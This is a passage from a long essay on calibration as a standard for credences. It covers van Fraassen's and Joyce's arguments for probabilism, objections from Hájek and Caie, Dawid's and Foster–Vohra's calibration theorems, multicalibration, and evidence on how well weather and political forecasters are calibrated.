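Van Fraassen has a decent answer to this. He counted informativeness as a separate virtue, and the third person would give up all of hers. Similarly, a person can ensure that all her beliefs are true by believing only trivialities, so the case arguably supports his comparison between calibration and truth. His theorem requires only that her credences could be calibrated in some possible world. Credences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 meet that requirement just as well as 0.5 does, so the theorem doesn't require her to retreat to 0.5.

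Joyce's underlying objection is harder to answer. He thinks a credence in a true proposition is always better the closer it is to 1, and a credence in a false one the closer it is to 0, whatever else the person believes. A credence can be better calibrated yet further from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses and tails on all the others. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss is perfectly calibrated and a credence of 0.993 is not, even though 0.993 is much closer to the truth.

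The frequentist replies that this begs the question. On the frequentist's view, although a belief should be true, a credence should match a frequency, so there is no reason to want a credence to be close to a truth value.

The example exaggerates the disagreement between Joyce and the frequentist. Someone who regards all the tosses as similar must give heads the same credence on each one, so if she gives it 0.993 on the first toss, she also gives it 0.993 on the 999 tosses that land tails. Her Brier score for the series is about 0.985, compared with 0.001 for someone who gives heads 0.001 every time. Joyce and the frequentist can therefore agree that 0.001 is the better policy, though they disagree about the first toss taken alone.

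An event such as human extinction, however, can happen only once. If AI causes it, then by Joyce's standard the colleague who said 99% did better than the researcher who said 5%, but a frequentist cannot rank the two without other cases.

### Joyce's alternative

Joyce keeps the general strategy but measures distance from truth values instead of frequencies. He introduces the idea with a game devised by de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage. A miser receives a dollar and announces a number for each proposition on a list. When she learns which propositions are true, she pays back a penalty equal to her Brier score. Suppose the list contains "rain" and "no rain", and she announces 0.6 and 0.2.

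| Numbers announced | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 10 cents | 50 cents |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 9 cents | 49 cents |

She could have saved a cent, whatever the weather, by announcing 0.7 and 0.3. One set of credences dominates another if it does better in every possible outcome, and here the coherent pair dominates her incoherent one.

This is not special to the numbers chosen. Let her credences be p in rain and q in no rain, and let p + q = 1 + e, so that e measures how far she is from coherence. Now subtract e/2 from each credence, which makes them add up to 1. If it rains, the sum of her squared errors changes from (1 − p)² + q² to

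(1 − p + e/2)² + (q − e/2)² = (1 − p)² + q² − e²/2.

If it stays dry, the sum falls by the same amount. In the example, e is −0.2, so the sum falls by 0.02 and the average by 0.01, which is the miser's cent.

De Finetti and Savage could choose any penalty because they assumed a person who always wants to keep her money. Joyce's penalty has to measure inaccuracy, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to reduce it. He therefore lays down six conditions that any measure of inaccuracy should meet, and proves that under every measure that meets them, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that dominates it.

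One of Joyce's six conditions for a measure of inaccuracy is that moving a credence towards the truth always reduces inaccuracy, which rules out calibration as a measure. Another is that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be less inaccurate than either. Without this condition, a person could become less accurate by raising her confidence in two propositions, then return to her original accuracy by raising it again by the same amount. Joyce thinks this would be absurd. Squared error meets all six conditions.

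A weakness of the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that it depends on accuracy being the only thing that ultimately makes credences good. Suppose the miser has excellent evidence for a credence of exactly 0.6 in rain. If she keeps it, no change to her 0.2 credence in dry weather guarantees an improvement, because lowering the 0.2 helps only if it rains and raising it helps only if it stays dry. To guarantee an improvement, she must give up the one credence that her evidence supports. Joyce says that people want their beliefs to be well justified as well as accurate. Defenders of his argument must therefore show that the value of following the evidence ultimately comes from accuracy.

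Joyce offers a way to defend the axioms without bets or frequencies, but he doesn't refute the view that credences aim at frequencies. He describes a different aim, which seems more natural for single events.

### Best cases and every case

Joyce's argument also uses a different rule of choice from van Fraassen's. Van Fraassen relied on the principle that a rational agent does not adopt an option that cannot achieve the best result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to this principle with a choice between £99 for certain and a gamble that pays either £0 or £100. Taking the £99 rules out the best possible result, £100, but many people would take it without knowing anything about the odds, and they do not seem irrational.

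The principle is flawed because it depends only on the best case. A woman who gives rain a credence of 0 and no rain a credence of 1 satisfies it, because there are worlds in which it never rains. But if it always rains, her credences are off by 1, the largest possible error. A man who gives rain 0.5 and no rain 0.49 fails, although his credences can never be off by more than 0.51.

This criticism of the principle seems right, but nothing among credences quite corresponds to the £99. The man would be closer to the frequencies in every world if he changed his credences to 0.505 and 0.495. If it rains on a proportion f of the days, the algebra above still works with f and 1 − f in place of the truth values 1 and 0, and the sum of squared gaps still falls by e²/2. So every incoherent pair of credences has a coherent alternative that is better calibrated whatever the value of f. A frequentist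 can give up the disputed principle and rely instead on dominance, which hardly anyone disputes.

Joyce describes the dominance form of the calibration argument at the start of his paper, and later describes van Fraassen's own version. Alan Hájek's *Arguments for—or against—Probabilism?* (2008) also addresses the dominance form and finds a gap in it.

Suppose a person gives 0.2 to rain and 0.7 to no rain. She could improve her calibration by moving to 0.25 and 0.75, which is a coherent pair. But Hájek notes that she could also improve it by moving to 0.2 and 0.75, which are still incoherent because they add up to 0.95. Measured by the largest gap, these credences are never further from the frequencies than her original ones, and they are closer if it rains on fewer than a quarter of the days. The pair 0.225 and 0.725 is also incoherent, and it is closer than her original pair in every world.

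The original theorem shows that anyone with incoherent credences could be better calibrated by being coherent. But they could also be better calibrated by being incoherent in a different way. If the possibility of better calibration were enough reason to adopt coherent credences, it would also be enough reason to adopt different incoherent ones.

The argument also needs the converse theorem, that no rival is better calibrated than a set of coherent credences in every world. The Dutch book argument lacked its own converse until Kemeny proved it in 1955. For calibration, van Fraassen had in effect already proved the converse in the easier half of his theorem. If a person's credences are coherent, there are worlds where the frequencies come as close as you like to them, and any given rival does worse in some of those worlds. For example, in a world where it rains on exactly one day in four,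 no credences are better calibrated than 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for no rain. Hájek's objection therefore succeeds against an argument that uses only the first theorem, but van Fraassen had proved an equivalence.

The objection applies more directly to Joyce, whose 1998 theorem shows that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate in every world, but doesn't show that coherent credences can't be beaten in the same way. This converse is easy to prove, at least for squared error. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a coherent person expects her own credences to score better than any others. If rival credences scored better in every world, she would have to expect them to score better than her own, which is a contradiction.

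Hájek also objects that a coherent person could be calibrated in some possible world but not in the actual one, and no theorem removes this objection. Suppose that the woman with credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain lives in a town where it rains on a quarter of the days. Her largest error is 0.05. A neighbour with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 is coherent but is off by 0.65. The most that coherence can guarantee the woman is an improvement of 0.05, from moving to 0.25 and 0.75, and it can't improve her neighbour's credences because they are already coherent.

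Van Fraassen could accept all of this, since he distinguished reasonable credences from vindicated ones. But it means his theorem gives no reason to expect a coherent forecaster to be well calibrated, or even better calibrated than an incoherent one.

### Which cases count as similar

Joyce also objects to the extra cases that van Fraassen adds, and dominance does not answer this objection. Van Fraassen must assume that there are as many of these cases as the test requires, all with the same credence and all logically independent of each other. Joyce considers these assumptions very strong and rather ad hoc, and sees no reason why rational credences should satisfy them.

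The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that the theorem's further conditions need a defence. The only condition it treats as uncontroversial is that a person must give similar propositions the same credence. The others also limit the theorem to propositions that attribute something to a subject, such as "today is wet", and not every set of opinions consists of such propositions.

Part of this objection can be answered. The argument doesn't require anyone to have opinions about a thousand imaginary days, just as a Dutch book argument doesn't require an actual bookmaker. And because van Fraassen's sets are finite, he doesn't have to assume there is a definite fact about how a coin would land if people went on tossing it forever.

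It is less clear why the extra days must be similar in van Fraassen's sense. He rejected looser tests partly because they would pass people who are obviously irrational, such as someone who hides two bad forecasts about rain among a thousand good ones about a die. He writes that there is "something drastically wrong" with the rain forecasts. Most people would agree, but their fault is that they break the axioms, and an argument for the axioms should not assume that breaking them is irrational.

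The man from Toronto could raise this objection. He fails only because van Fraassen tests his snow and precipitation forecasts on the same set of days. Van Fraassen did this because he wanted the added days to fall in the same reference classes as today, and he gave this reason without mentioning the axioms. But the man can accept that reason for each question separately. He puts today in one class for snow and in another for precipitation, and he can ask why a day must match today in both respects before it counts for either.

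Perhaps the best answer is that he has to use both numbers on the same day. If he is deciding whether to cycle to work, he wants to know about days like this one, and no set of days could fit both numbers. This is a sensible reason, but it appeals to the practical use of credences, and van Fraassen had hoped to rely only on the aim of matching frequencies. This objection is the most serious so far. The theorem is correct, but once the same days must be used for every question, the axioms follow by counting, so nearly all of the philosophical difficulty is in justifying that condition.

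### A sentence about one's own credence

Michael Caie's *Calibration and Probabilism* (2014) attacks the argument from the other side, with a person who obeys the axioms but still can't be calibrated. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains the example and suggests a repair. It concerns a woman called Annie and this sentence:

(*) Annie's credence that sentence (*) is true is not 0.5 or more.

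Annie understands the sentence, so she is certain that it is true if and only if her credence in it is not 0.5 or more. Suppose her credence is 0.3. Then the sentence is true. To calibrate her, we need to add similar sentences until only about 30% of them are true. But each similar sentence must be related to her credence in it in the same way, or her certainty about that relation would not be calibrated either. She must also give each one a credence of 0.3, so they are all true, and she is off by 0.7 no matter how many we add.

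If Annie's credence is instead 0.8, all the sentences are false and she is off by 0.8. She does best at exactly 0.5, where the sentences are still all false and she is off by 0.5. Van Fraassen's principle therefore implies that she is irrational whatever credence she has in the sentence. Yet she can obey the axioms, for example by giving 0.3 to the sentence, 0.7 to its negation and 1 to the statement of when it is true. The sentence is also not a version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), because it can be true or false without contradiction.

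One might reply that she should have no credence in such an odd sentence. But Caie shows that she would then violate the principle by giving any credence above zero to the statement of when the sentence is true. This is much harder to accept, because that statement only spells out what the sentence means.

Something similar can happen with ordinary forecasts. Suppose a town closes its flood barrier on stormy nights if its forecaster gives a flood a probability of 0.5 or more, and that it floods on every stormy night when the barrier is open, but never when it is closed. If she announces the same probability every time, it will differ from the frequency of floods by at least 0.5. Van Fraassen could attribute this to bad luck, since the town has a different policy in some possible worlds. There are no such worlds in Annie's case, because the connection between her credence and the truth is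 part of the sentence.

Mahtani compares the case to what Roy Sorensen calls an epistemic blindspot. The statement "it is raining and Annie does not believe that it is raining" is consistent, and other people can truly believe it, but Annie cannot. Mahtani thinks that we should judge whether beliefs are rational by whether their contents are consistent, not by whether the person who holds them could hold them truly. Similarly, she suggests that a set of credences is acceptable if it could be calibrated, even if it could not be calibrated when Annie holds it. Someone else could give 0.3 to each of many sentences about Annie and be perfectly calibrated, in a world where her credence is below 0.5 for 30% of them. Annie's credences have the same content, so they are acceptable too.

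Caie answered in the comments below Mahtani's post. He considers this the best way to rescue the calibration argument, but he doubts that it can be justified. If calibration is a goal, Annie should care how well calibrated she would be if she had a given set of credences. If it is not a goal, it is unclear why anyone should care whether her credences could be calibrated in the abstract. He also draws the opposite lesson from the rain example. It seems irrational for Annie to believe that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it is raining, and this seems to be precisely because the belief could not be true if she held it. He adds that these points are far from decisive.

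Caie himself holds that people cannot be obliged to do the impossible, so we should drop the principle that condemns Annie. If credences aim at frequencies, a person who cannot match them should come as close as she can, which in some cases means being incoherent. For instance, if closeness is measured by squared gaps, Annie does best by giving 0.5 to the sentence and 1 to its negation. The sentence is then false, so her gaps are 0.5 and 0, whereas any coherent pair of credences leaves two gaps of at least 0.5.

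None of this favours Joyce over van Fraassen. As Caie points out, sentences like Annie's cause the same trouble for the accuracy argument and the Dutch book argument, because her credence determines both which bets pay and which truth values she is aiming at. His objection succeeds against the claim that every rational credence must be coherent because coherence would allow its holder to be calibrated. It does not affect the argument as applied to opinions about rain, horses and other matters whose truth does not depend on the opinion. For these opinions, it makes no difference whether we evaluate the credences in the abstract or as hers.

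### Updating, and a return to Ramsey

All of these arguments are about credences held at a single time. Marc Lange's *Calibration and the Epistemological Role of Bayesian Conditionalization* (1999) applied calibration to how credences should change. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, a person who learns E should change her credence in A to her earlier credence in A and E together, divided by her earlier credence in E.

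An example shows how conditionalization is connected with calibration. Suppose that 40 of 100 days are overcast and that it snows on 12 days, 10 of them overcast. A forecaster who has not looked outside gives 0.4 to an overcast day, 0.12 to snow and 0.1 to both, and these credences are perfectly calibrated. If she then sees that today is overcast and conditionalizes, her credence in snow becomes 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If she does this on every overcast day, she is still perfectly calibrated, because it snows on 10 of those 40 days. If she changed her credence to 0.35 instead, it would be 0.1 higher than the frequency of snow on those days.

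On the other 60 days, the rule gives her a credence of 0.02/0.6, or about 0.033, which also matches the frequency. Conditionalizing keeps her calibrated and lets her separate snowier days from less snowy ones, which she could not do when she said 0.12 every day. But the rule only preserves calibration she already has. If her earlier credence that a day would be both overcast and snowy had been 0.2, applying the rule correctly would have given her a credence in snow of 0.5 on overcast days, which is 0.25 too high.

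Later work has used calibration to support Joyce's approach, by deriving measures of accuracy from Ramsey's remark that the best degree of expectation about yellow toadstools is the proportion that are unwholesome. Suppose there are n yellow toadstools, of which k are unwholesome, and a person's habit of expectation gives each of them the same credence x. Write s(1, x) for the inaccuracy of x when a toadstool is unwholesome and s(0, x) for its inaccuracy when it is not. The average inaccuracy of the habit is

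(k/n) × s(1, x) + (1 − k/n) × s(0, x).

If Ramsey was right, this must be smallest when x = k/n. But the formula also gives the inaccuracy that a person with credence k/n in a single proposition expects from x. So if a measure fits Ramsey's view of every such habit, a person with credence k/n expects to do best by that measure with exactly that credence. This makes the measure a proper scoring rule, at least for credences that are fractions, and for all other credences too if it has no sudden jumps.

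The absolute difference fails Ramsey's condition for the same reason it fails as a score for weather forecasters. If one toadstool in twenty is unwholesome, a habit of expecting none to be scores better on this measure than a habit of giving each a 5% chance. Squared error meets the condition because it is lowest at 5%. Other measures also meet it, so Ramsey's remark does not single out the Brier score.

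This derivation partly reconciles Joyce with the frequentists. Squared error compares each credence with the truth about one proposition, as Joyce wants, and in the series of 1,000 tosses, 0.993 still scores better than 0.001 for the toss that lands heads. But a person who must give every toss the same credence will get the best total score with 0.001, the frequency of heads.

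## What a calibrated track record proves: theorems from 1982 on

Van Fraassen's theorem shows only that a coherent forecaster could match the frequencies in some possible world. The statistician A. P. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome must be certain that she will be calibrated in the actual world in the long run.

### Certainty about one's own record

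Each evening, Dawid's forecaster announces her credence in rain tomorrow, knowing everything that has happened so far, including how her earlier forecasts turned out. A critic then checks her on some of the days. He can pick them by any rule, such as "every day for which she says about 30%" or "every day after a wet day", as long as he can tell by the evening before whether a day counts. Otherwise he could pick only the days that turn out dry, and almost any forecaster would look bad.

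Let p be the proportion of wet days among the first n days that the critic picks, and let π be the forecaster's average forecast for those days. The theorem is that she must give credence 1 to the claim that, if the rule goes on picking days forever, the gap between p and π shrinks to zero.

Each day's error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus her forecast. Under her own probabilities, the expected error is always zero, because if she expected it to be positive she would have announced a higher number. This is true whatever her earlier errors were, so she expects the errors to cancel out over time. Under the same probabilities, the variance of a single error is at most 1/4, so the standard deviation of the average error over n days is at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 days and 0.005 for 10,000.

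None of this depends on the actual weather. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and therefore certain of being calibrated, but a week of ordinary weather would probably prove them wrong.

The certainty is awkward when a record goes badly. Suppose that each evening the forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum in Denver has a 50% chance of exceeding. On 80 of the first 100 days, the maximum exceeds it. By her own credences, this was as unlikely as getting 80 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of less than one in a billion. An observer would conclude that she guesses too low and should add a few degrees. But she already knew her record when she named each temperature. If she now corrects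 tomorrow's figure because of that same record, she holds two different credences in one event on the same evidence. Dawid concludes that a forecaster who recalibrates in this way is incoherent.

He found this hard to accept because of the principle that people should not give zero credence to anything that could happen, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. Dawid allowed exceptions for events such as a dart landing on one exact point, but a bad long-run record is different because many real forecasters are poorly calibrated. He advised forecasters to treat their own credences as a hospital treats a statistical program for diagnosis, relying on them while they seem to work and revising or replacing them when they clearly conflict with the results. He admitted that he had no clear principles for when to do this, and no guarantee that the incoherent forecaster would end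 up better calibrated than the coherent one.

Kadane was less troubled. The forecaster in the theorem never forgets anything and has worked out in advance how every possible observation, and every new meteorological theory, would change her mind. Nobody can do this, but Kadane did not think it unreasonable for someone who could to believe that, in the infinitely distant future, she would have learned all there is to learn about tomorrow's rain. This seems a good defence of coherence as an ideal. It also makes recalibration look sensible for actual people, whose bad records often show that they failed to think something through.

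The theorem implies that a forecaster's confidence in her own calibration gives an outside assessor no evidence that she is calibrated. If the researcher who gives extinction 5% and the colleague who gives it 99% each made a long series of forecasts, coherence alone would require both to be certain of being calibrated.

### Weather that defeats any method

The conflict would disappear if some coherent method were calibrated whatever happened. Dawid doubted that one existed, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none does. An opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method can make her miscalibrated by giving rain a different chance from the one she is about to announce. If he gives rain a 90% chance each time she announces 40%, it will rain on about 90% of those days.

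Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes a simpler opponent, who makes it snow on every day with a forecast below 0.5 and on no other day. The town with the flood barrier is an opponent of this kind, although it isn't trying to make its forecaster wrong.

Mark Schervish, another statistician, showed that for any given method, uncountably many such sequences defeat it, and that uncountably many defeat every method a computer could carry out. Dawid replied that this second set must still be sparse, because every coherent forecaster with a computable method gives it a credence of zero.

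Belot replies with a different sense of "sparse", taken from topology, in which the weather sequences that leave a forecaster calibrated are the sparse ones. In a game that illustrates this, two players take turns writing out the weather, each adding as many days as he likes. One wants the forecaster to be calibrated and the other wants to spoil her record. The spoiler always wins, because at each turn he can add days that go against her forecasts until they outweigh everything written so far. Since he always gets another turn, her errors never settle down to zero.

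We seem to learn little about actual forecasters from either measure of rarity. Dawid's relies on the forecasters' own credences, which are themselves in doubt. Belot's makes it equally typical for a coin to have no long-run frequency of heads, since a player could keep adding long runs of heads at one turn and of tails at the next, but hardly anyone expects this of coins. Whether a particular forecaster does well is an empirical question, and the obvious way to answer it is to look at her record.

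### Forecasters who aim at the score

A forecaster who knows people will judge her by her calibration may start to aim for a good calibration score. Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that calibration alone is not a proper score, because it can reward her for misreporting her credence. Joyce later took up his criticism of calibration.

A two-day example shows this. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.9 for Monday and 0.1 for Tuesday, and she regards the two days as independent. If she announces these numbers, each forecast forms its own group, and her expected calibration error is 0.09. If she announces 0.5 for both days, they form a single group. She thinks there is an 82% chance that exactly one day will be wet, which would make her calibration error zero, and an 18% chance that both or neither will be, which would make it 0.25. Her expected error is therefore 0.045, so she halves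 it by hiding what she knows about each day. The Brier score removes this incentive because it also counts resolution. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.09 if she announces her real credences and 0.25 if she announces 0.5 twice.

A forecaster can also improve her record by announcing a probability she doesn't believe. Suppose she has announced 0.7 on nine days, of which seven were wet. Tonight the sky is clear, and she is nearly sure that tomorrow will be dry. If she announces 0.7 anyway and the day is dry, seven of her ten 0.7 days will have been wet, and her 0.7 forecasts will be perfectly calibrated. Dawid noticed that forecasters might cheat like this, but he pointed out that they might still fail other checks. If she does it often, a critic who looks only at the days after clear evenings will find many forecasts of 0.7 and hardly any rain.

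In a long record, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible. With a thousand days like Monday and a thousand like Tuesday, the honest forecaster expects a calibration error of 0.00009, and the forecaster who always says 0.5 expects half that. Both end up almost perfectly calibrated, although the one who always says 0.5 has told her listeners nothing about which days will be wet.

### Calibration without knowledge

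The survey *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) compares three forecasters in a place where it rains every second day.

| | Dry days | Wet days | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second forecaster | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third forecaster | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated despite not having noticed the pattern, while the third, who has plainly noticed it, is slightly miscalibrated.

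A critic can expose the first forecaster by separating the odd days from the even ones. The forecaster says 0.5 every day, but it never rains on odd days and always rains on even days. This check fails if the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet ones, because then half of the odd days and half of the even days are wet, and the constant 0.5 passes. The critic would have to think of checking the days that follow two dry days, all of which are wet. Any short list of such rules misses some simple patterns.

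The first forecaster had to know that half of all days are wet. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can get as close as she likes to calibration on any sequence of events, if she chooses her numbers partly at random. This holds even if the opponent who controls the weather knows her method, provided he settles each day's weather before he sees which number she has drawn. If he could see the number first, he could use Belot's trick to prevent her from being calibrated.

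In one such procedure, the forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each value she keeps a running total of the wet days on which she announced it, minus the number her forecasts implied. For example, if seven of the ten days on which she announced 0.4 were wet, the total for 0.4 is +3. If some value has a total of exactly zero, she announces it. Otherwise, because the total for 0 can never be negative and the total for 1 can never be positive, there must be two neighbouring values where the lower has a positive total and the upper has a negative one. She chooses between those two at random.

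If the totals are +3 for 0.4 and −2 for 0.5, she announces 0.4 with probability 2/5 and 0.5 with probability 3/5. Rain tomorrow would make her record worse if she draws 0.4 and better if she draws 0.5, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities the two effects nearly cancel in either case, so the opponent gains almost nothing by choosing the weather. She can make the remaining error as small as she likes by using finer steps and forecasting for long enough.

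She never looks at the sky. The same procedure would make her calibrated about elections or share prices.

Stricter tests of a single forecaster have the same problem. Foster and Vohra report that Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra found a procedure that is calibrated on every subsequence a computer program could pick out from past outcomes. Sandroni then proved a more general result about tests that end after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would very probably pass such a test, whatever those probabilities were, then some randomized method passes it with the same high probability on every sequence, without any knowledge of the subject. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a forecaster without such knowledge can treat it as a random choice among the tests the critic might be using.

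Lance Fortnow and Vohra found one way round this result. They devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if she can find the factors of very large numbers, which is thought to be beyond any practical computer. A method for passing the test without knowledge still exists, but it may take far more computation than running the test.

A second forecaster is a more practical help. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration on days sorted by what both forecasters announced, and they proved that no ignorant method is sure to pass this check. In the place where it rains every second day, a critic who hasn't noticed the pattern can rely on a second forecaster who has. He would sort the days when the first forecaster said 0.5 by whether the second said 0 or 1, and would find that it never rained in one group and always rained in the other.

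Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, had already proved that any two series of forecasts that meet a strict enough standard of calibration must agree in the long run. If one forecaster's probability of rain kept exceeding another's by at least 0.1, a critic could pick out the days on which this happened, and the frequency of rain on those days could not match both forecasters' averages. Dawid suggested that the values on which they agree can count as objectively correct probabilities for that sequence of events, without repeated trials of the same event. But the correct values depend on the information that the forecasters use. One series might be correct for people who have only an almanac, and a different one for people who can also look out of the window. The problem of choosing a reference class therefore becomes the problem of choosing which information to use,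 and the theorem does not solve it.

Together, these results mean that poor calibration shows a forecaster is bad, but good calibration is only weak evidence of knowledge. Someone who gave a 0.7 chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half the days would be poorly calibrated. Few human forecasters are likely to achieve good calibration with a randomized procedure, but anyone can achieve it by copying a frequency from an almanac.

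A calibrated forecast is still useful to people who act on it, regardless of what the forecaster knows. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, shows that calibration on a finite set of predictions lets a decision-maker predict how well a policy will do on that set. Suppose a market trader earns £50 if she opens her stall on a dry day and loses £100 if she opens it on a wet one. When the forecast gives a 0.3 chance of rain, she expects to make £5, so she opens. If the forecaster is calibrated over a hundred such days, 30 of them are wet and she makes 70 × £50 − 30 × £100 = £500, as she expected.

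Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove a general version of this. In the long run, people who act on calibrated forecasts could have gained almost nothing by responding differently to any of the announced numbers, whatever they stand to win or lose, within some fixed limit. Forecasts can provide this benefit without being informative. Suppose the trader lives where it rains every second day. The first forecaster tells her 0.5 every evening, so she never opens. With the second forecaster's numbers, she would earn £50 every other day.

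### Many classes at once

If anyone can achieve calibration, a forecaster's expertise must lie in which days she groups together under the same forecast. Foster and Hart use this to beat an existing forecaster by calibrating her forecasts, a method they call "calibeating", without knowing anything she doesn't. On a day when she says 0.8, they announce the proportion of her earlier 0.8 days that were wet. In the long run, this does at least as well as her own forecasts would have done if each had been replaced in hindsight with the actual proportion of wet days among all the days she gave that forecast.

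Their 2026 paper examines whether such guarantees depend on squared error. Calibration doesn't depend on it, because forecasts that are calibrated by the usual measure are also calibrated under every proper scoring rule with bounded penalties. Calibeating may not carry over, because one way of sorting days can be better than another under one proper score and worse under a different one. But the simple procedure just described works for all proper scores whose penalties change gradually with the forecast.

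The method extends to several forecasters, so it helps when two forecasts come from different reference classes, a problem van Fraassen left unsolved. Suppose one forecaster gives snow a probability of 1/5 today and another gives it 1/3. The listener looks up the earlier days on which the first said 1/5 and the second said 1/3. If it snowed on five of twenty such days, she announces 1/4. In the long run she does at least as well as either forecaster, without having to decide which reference class was right.

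She does need enough earlier days with the same combination of forecasts. Ten forecasters who each use eleven values can produce about 26 billion combinations, so nearly all would never come up.

Multicalibration avoids some of this multiplication. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced it in 2018 for programs that make predictions about people. Suppose a bank's program gives 1,000 borrowers a 20% chance of default, and 200 of them default. The program is calibrated on these borrowers as a whole, even if 30% of those from one half of the city defaulted and 10% of those from the other half. Multicalibration requires the predictions to be approximately calibrated within every group on a long list. The groups may overlap, but each is checked separately, so nobody has to divide the borrowers into tiny cells, one for each combination of groups.

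A program can reach this standard by repeated correction. It looks within each group for people who share a prediction but whose outcome frequency differs from it by at least a set amount, changes their prediction to that frequency, and searches again. Correcting one group can create a gap in another, but the process still ends because each correction reduces the average squared error. If the people corrected make up a share w of the population and the gap is g, the reduction is wg². Suppose the program only corrects gaps of at least 0.05 that affect at least 5% of the population. Each correction then lowers the error by at least 0.000125. Since the error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, the program can make at most 8,000 corrections.

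Multicalibration makes the choice of a reference class less pressing. Suppose a multicalibrated program gives the non-smoking philosophy professor a 60% probability of living to 80. Then about 60% of the males who get that probability reach 80, and the same is true of the non-smokers. He doesn't have to pick one of these classes and ignore the other. There are probably too few philosophy professors for the program to check its calibration on them.

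He still depends on whoever chose the groups on the list. If the months are the only groups and it rains every second day, a constant forecast of 0.5 passes because it is calibrated in each month to within about a day. Forecasts that correctly alternate between 0 and 1 also pass, although they disagree with the constant forecast every day. A longer list rules out more of these rival forecasts, but it also adds smaller groups, whose frequencies are less reliable. Each correction moves a prediction towards an observed frequency, so the method cannot correct predictions in a class where no outcome is yet known.

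## How well calibrated forecasters have been, from weather to world politics

The theorems do not establish how well calibrated actual people are. Weather forecasters have unusually good conditions for learning, because they answer nearly the same question every day and learn the outcome by the next day. Even so, the forecaster whose record Brier examined in 1950 was overconfident when he thought rain was very likely.

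### Weather forecasters and quiz players

In 1965 the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide, so its forecasters soon had years of practice and feedback. Temperature forecasts are harder to score than rain forecasts because temperature can take many values. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler asked four experienced forecasters for a range of temperatures and the probability that the day's maximum or minimum would fall inside it. Forecasters are calibrated on this task if, for example, three quarters of the ranges they give a 75% probability contain the actual temperature.

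Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American results for rain and temperature and concluded that forecasters can state reliable (in meteorology, well-calibrated) probabilities. These were personal judgments about single days, so opinions about single events can match frequencies in practice as well as in some possible world.

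Calibration is harder over longer periods. American seasonal outlooks for 1995 to 1998 were poorly calibrated, largely because forecasters started from the frequencies of 1961 to 1990, when the weather was cooler and drier. The temperature outlooks still had good resolution, since forecasters gave higher probabilities of warmth to the seasons that turned out warmer.

People without daily feedback are less well calibrated. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed laboratory studies in which people answered general-knowledge questions and said how likely they were to be right. People typically overestimated their accuracy by a wide margin on hard questions and often underestimated it slightly on easy ones, so a person's calibration depends partly on which questions she gets.

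### Political experts and the tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 political experts between 1984 and 2003, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts struggled to beat both people from other fields and a simple extrapolation of base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. People often cite the book as proof that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject that reading in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

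From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran forecasting tournaments to find better methods. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited thousands of volunteers, scored their forecasts about world politics, and each year put the most accurate 2% or so into teams of "superforecasters".

According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This finding concerns resolution, and it doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the superforecasters also had each other's help. Training had a smaller effect. Welton Chang and colleagues found in 2016 that a module lasting less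 than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone in the first year.

The project also gained from the way it combined forecasts. In a 2015 talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation, Tetlock mentioned giving extra weight to the best forecasters and "extremizing" the average (moving it away from 50%). Extremizing can help because an average of calibrated forecasts can be underconfident. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each has a separate piece of evidence that makes the event twice as likely as not. Each forecasts 67%, so their average is also 67%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 4 to 1, which is 80%.

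Rounding the tournament forecasts to the coarse categories recommended for intelligence analysts consistently makes them less accurate. This loss of accuracy does not depend on extreme probabilities or short-term forecasts.

### One test for unlike events

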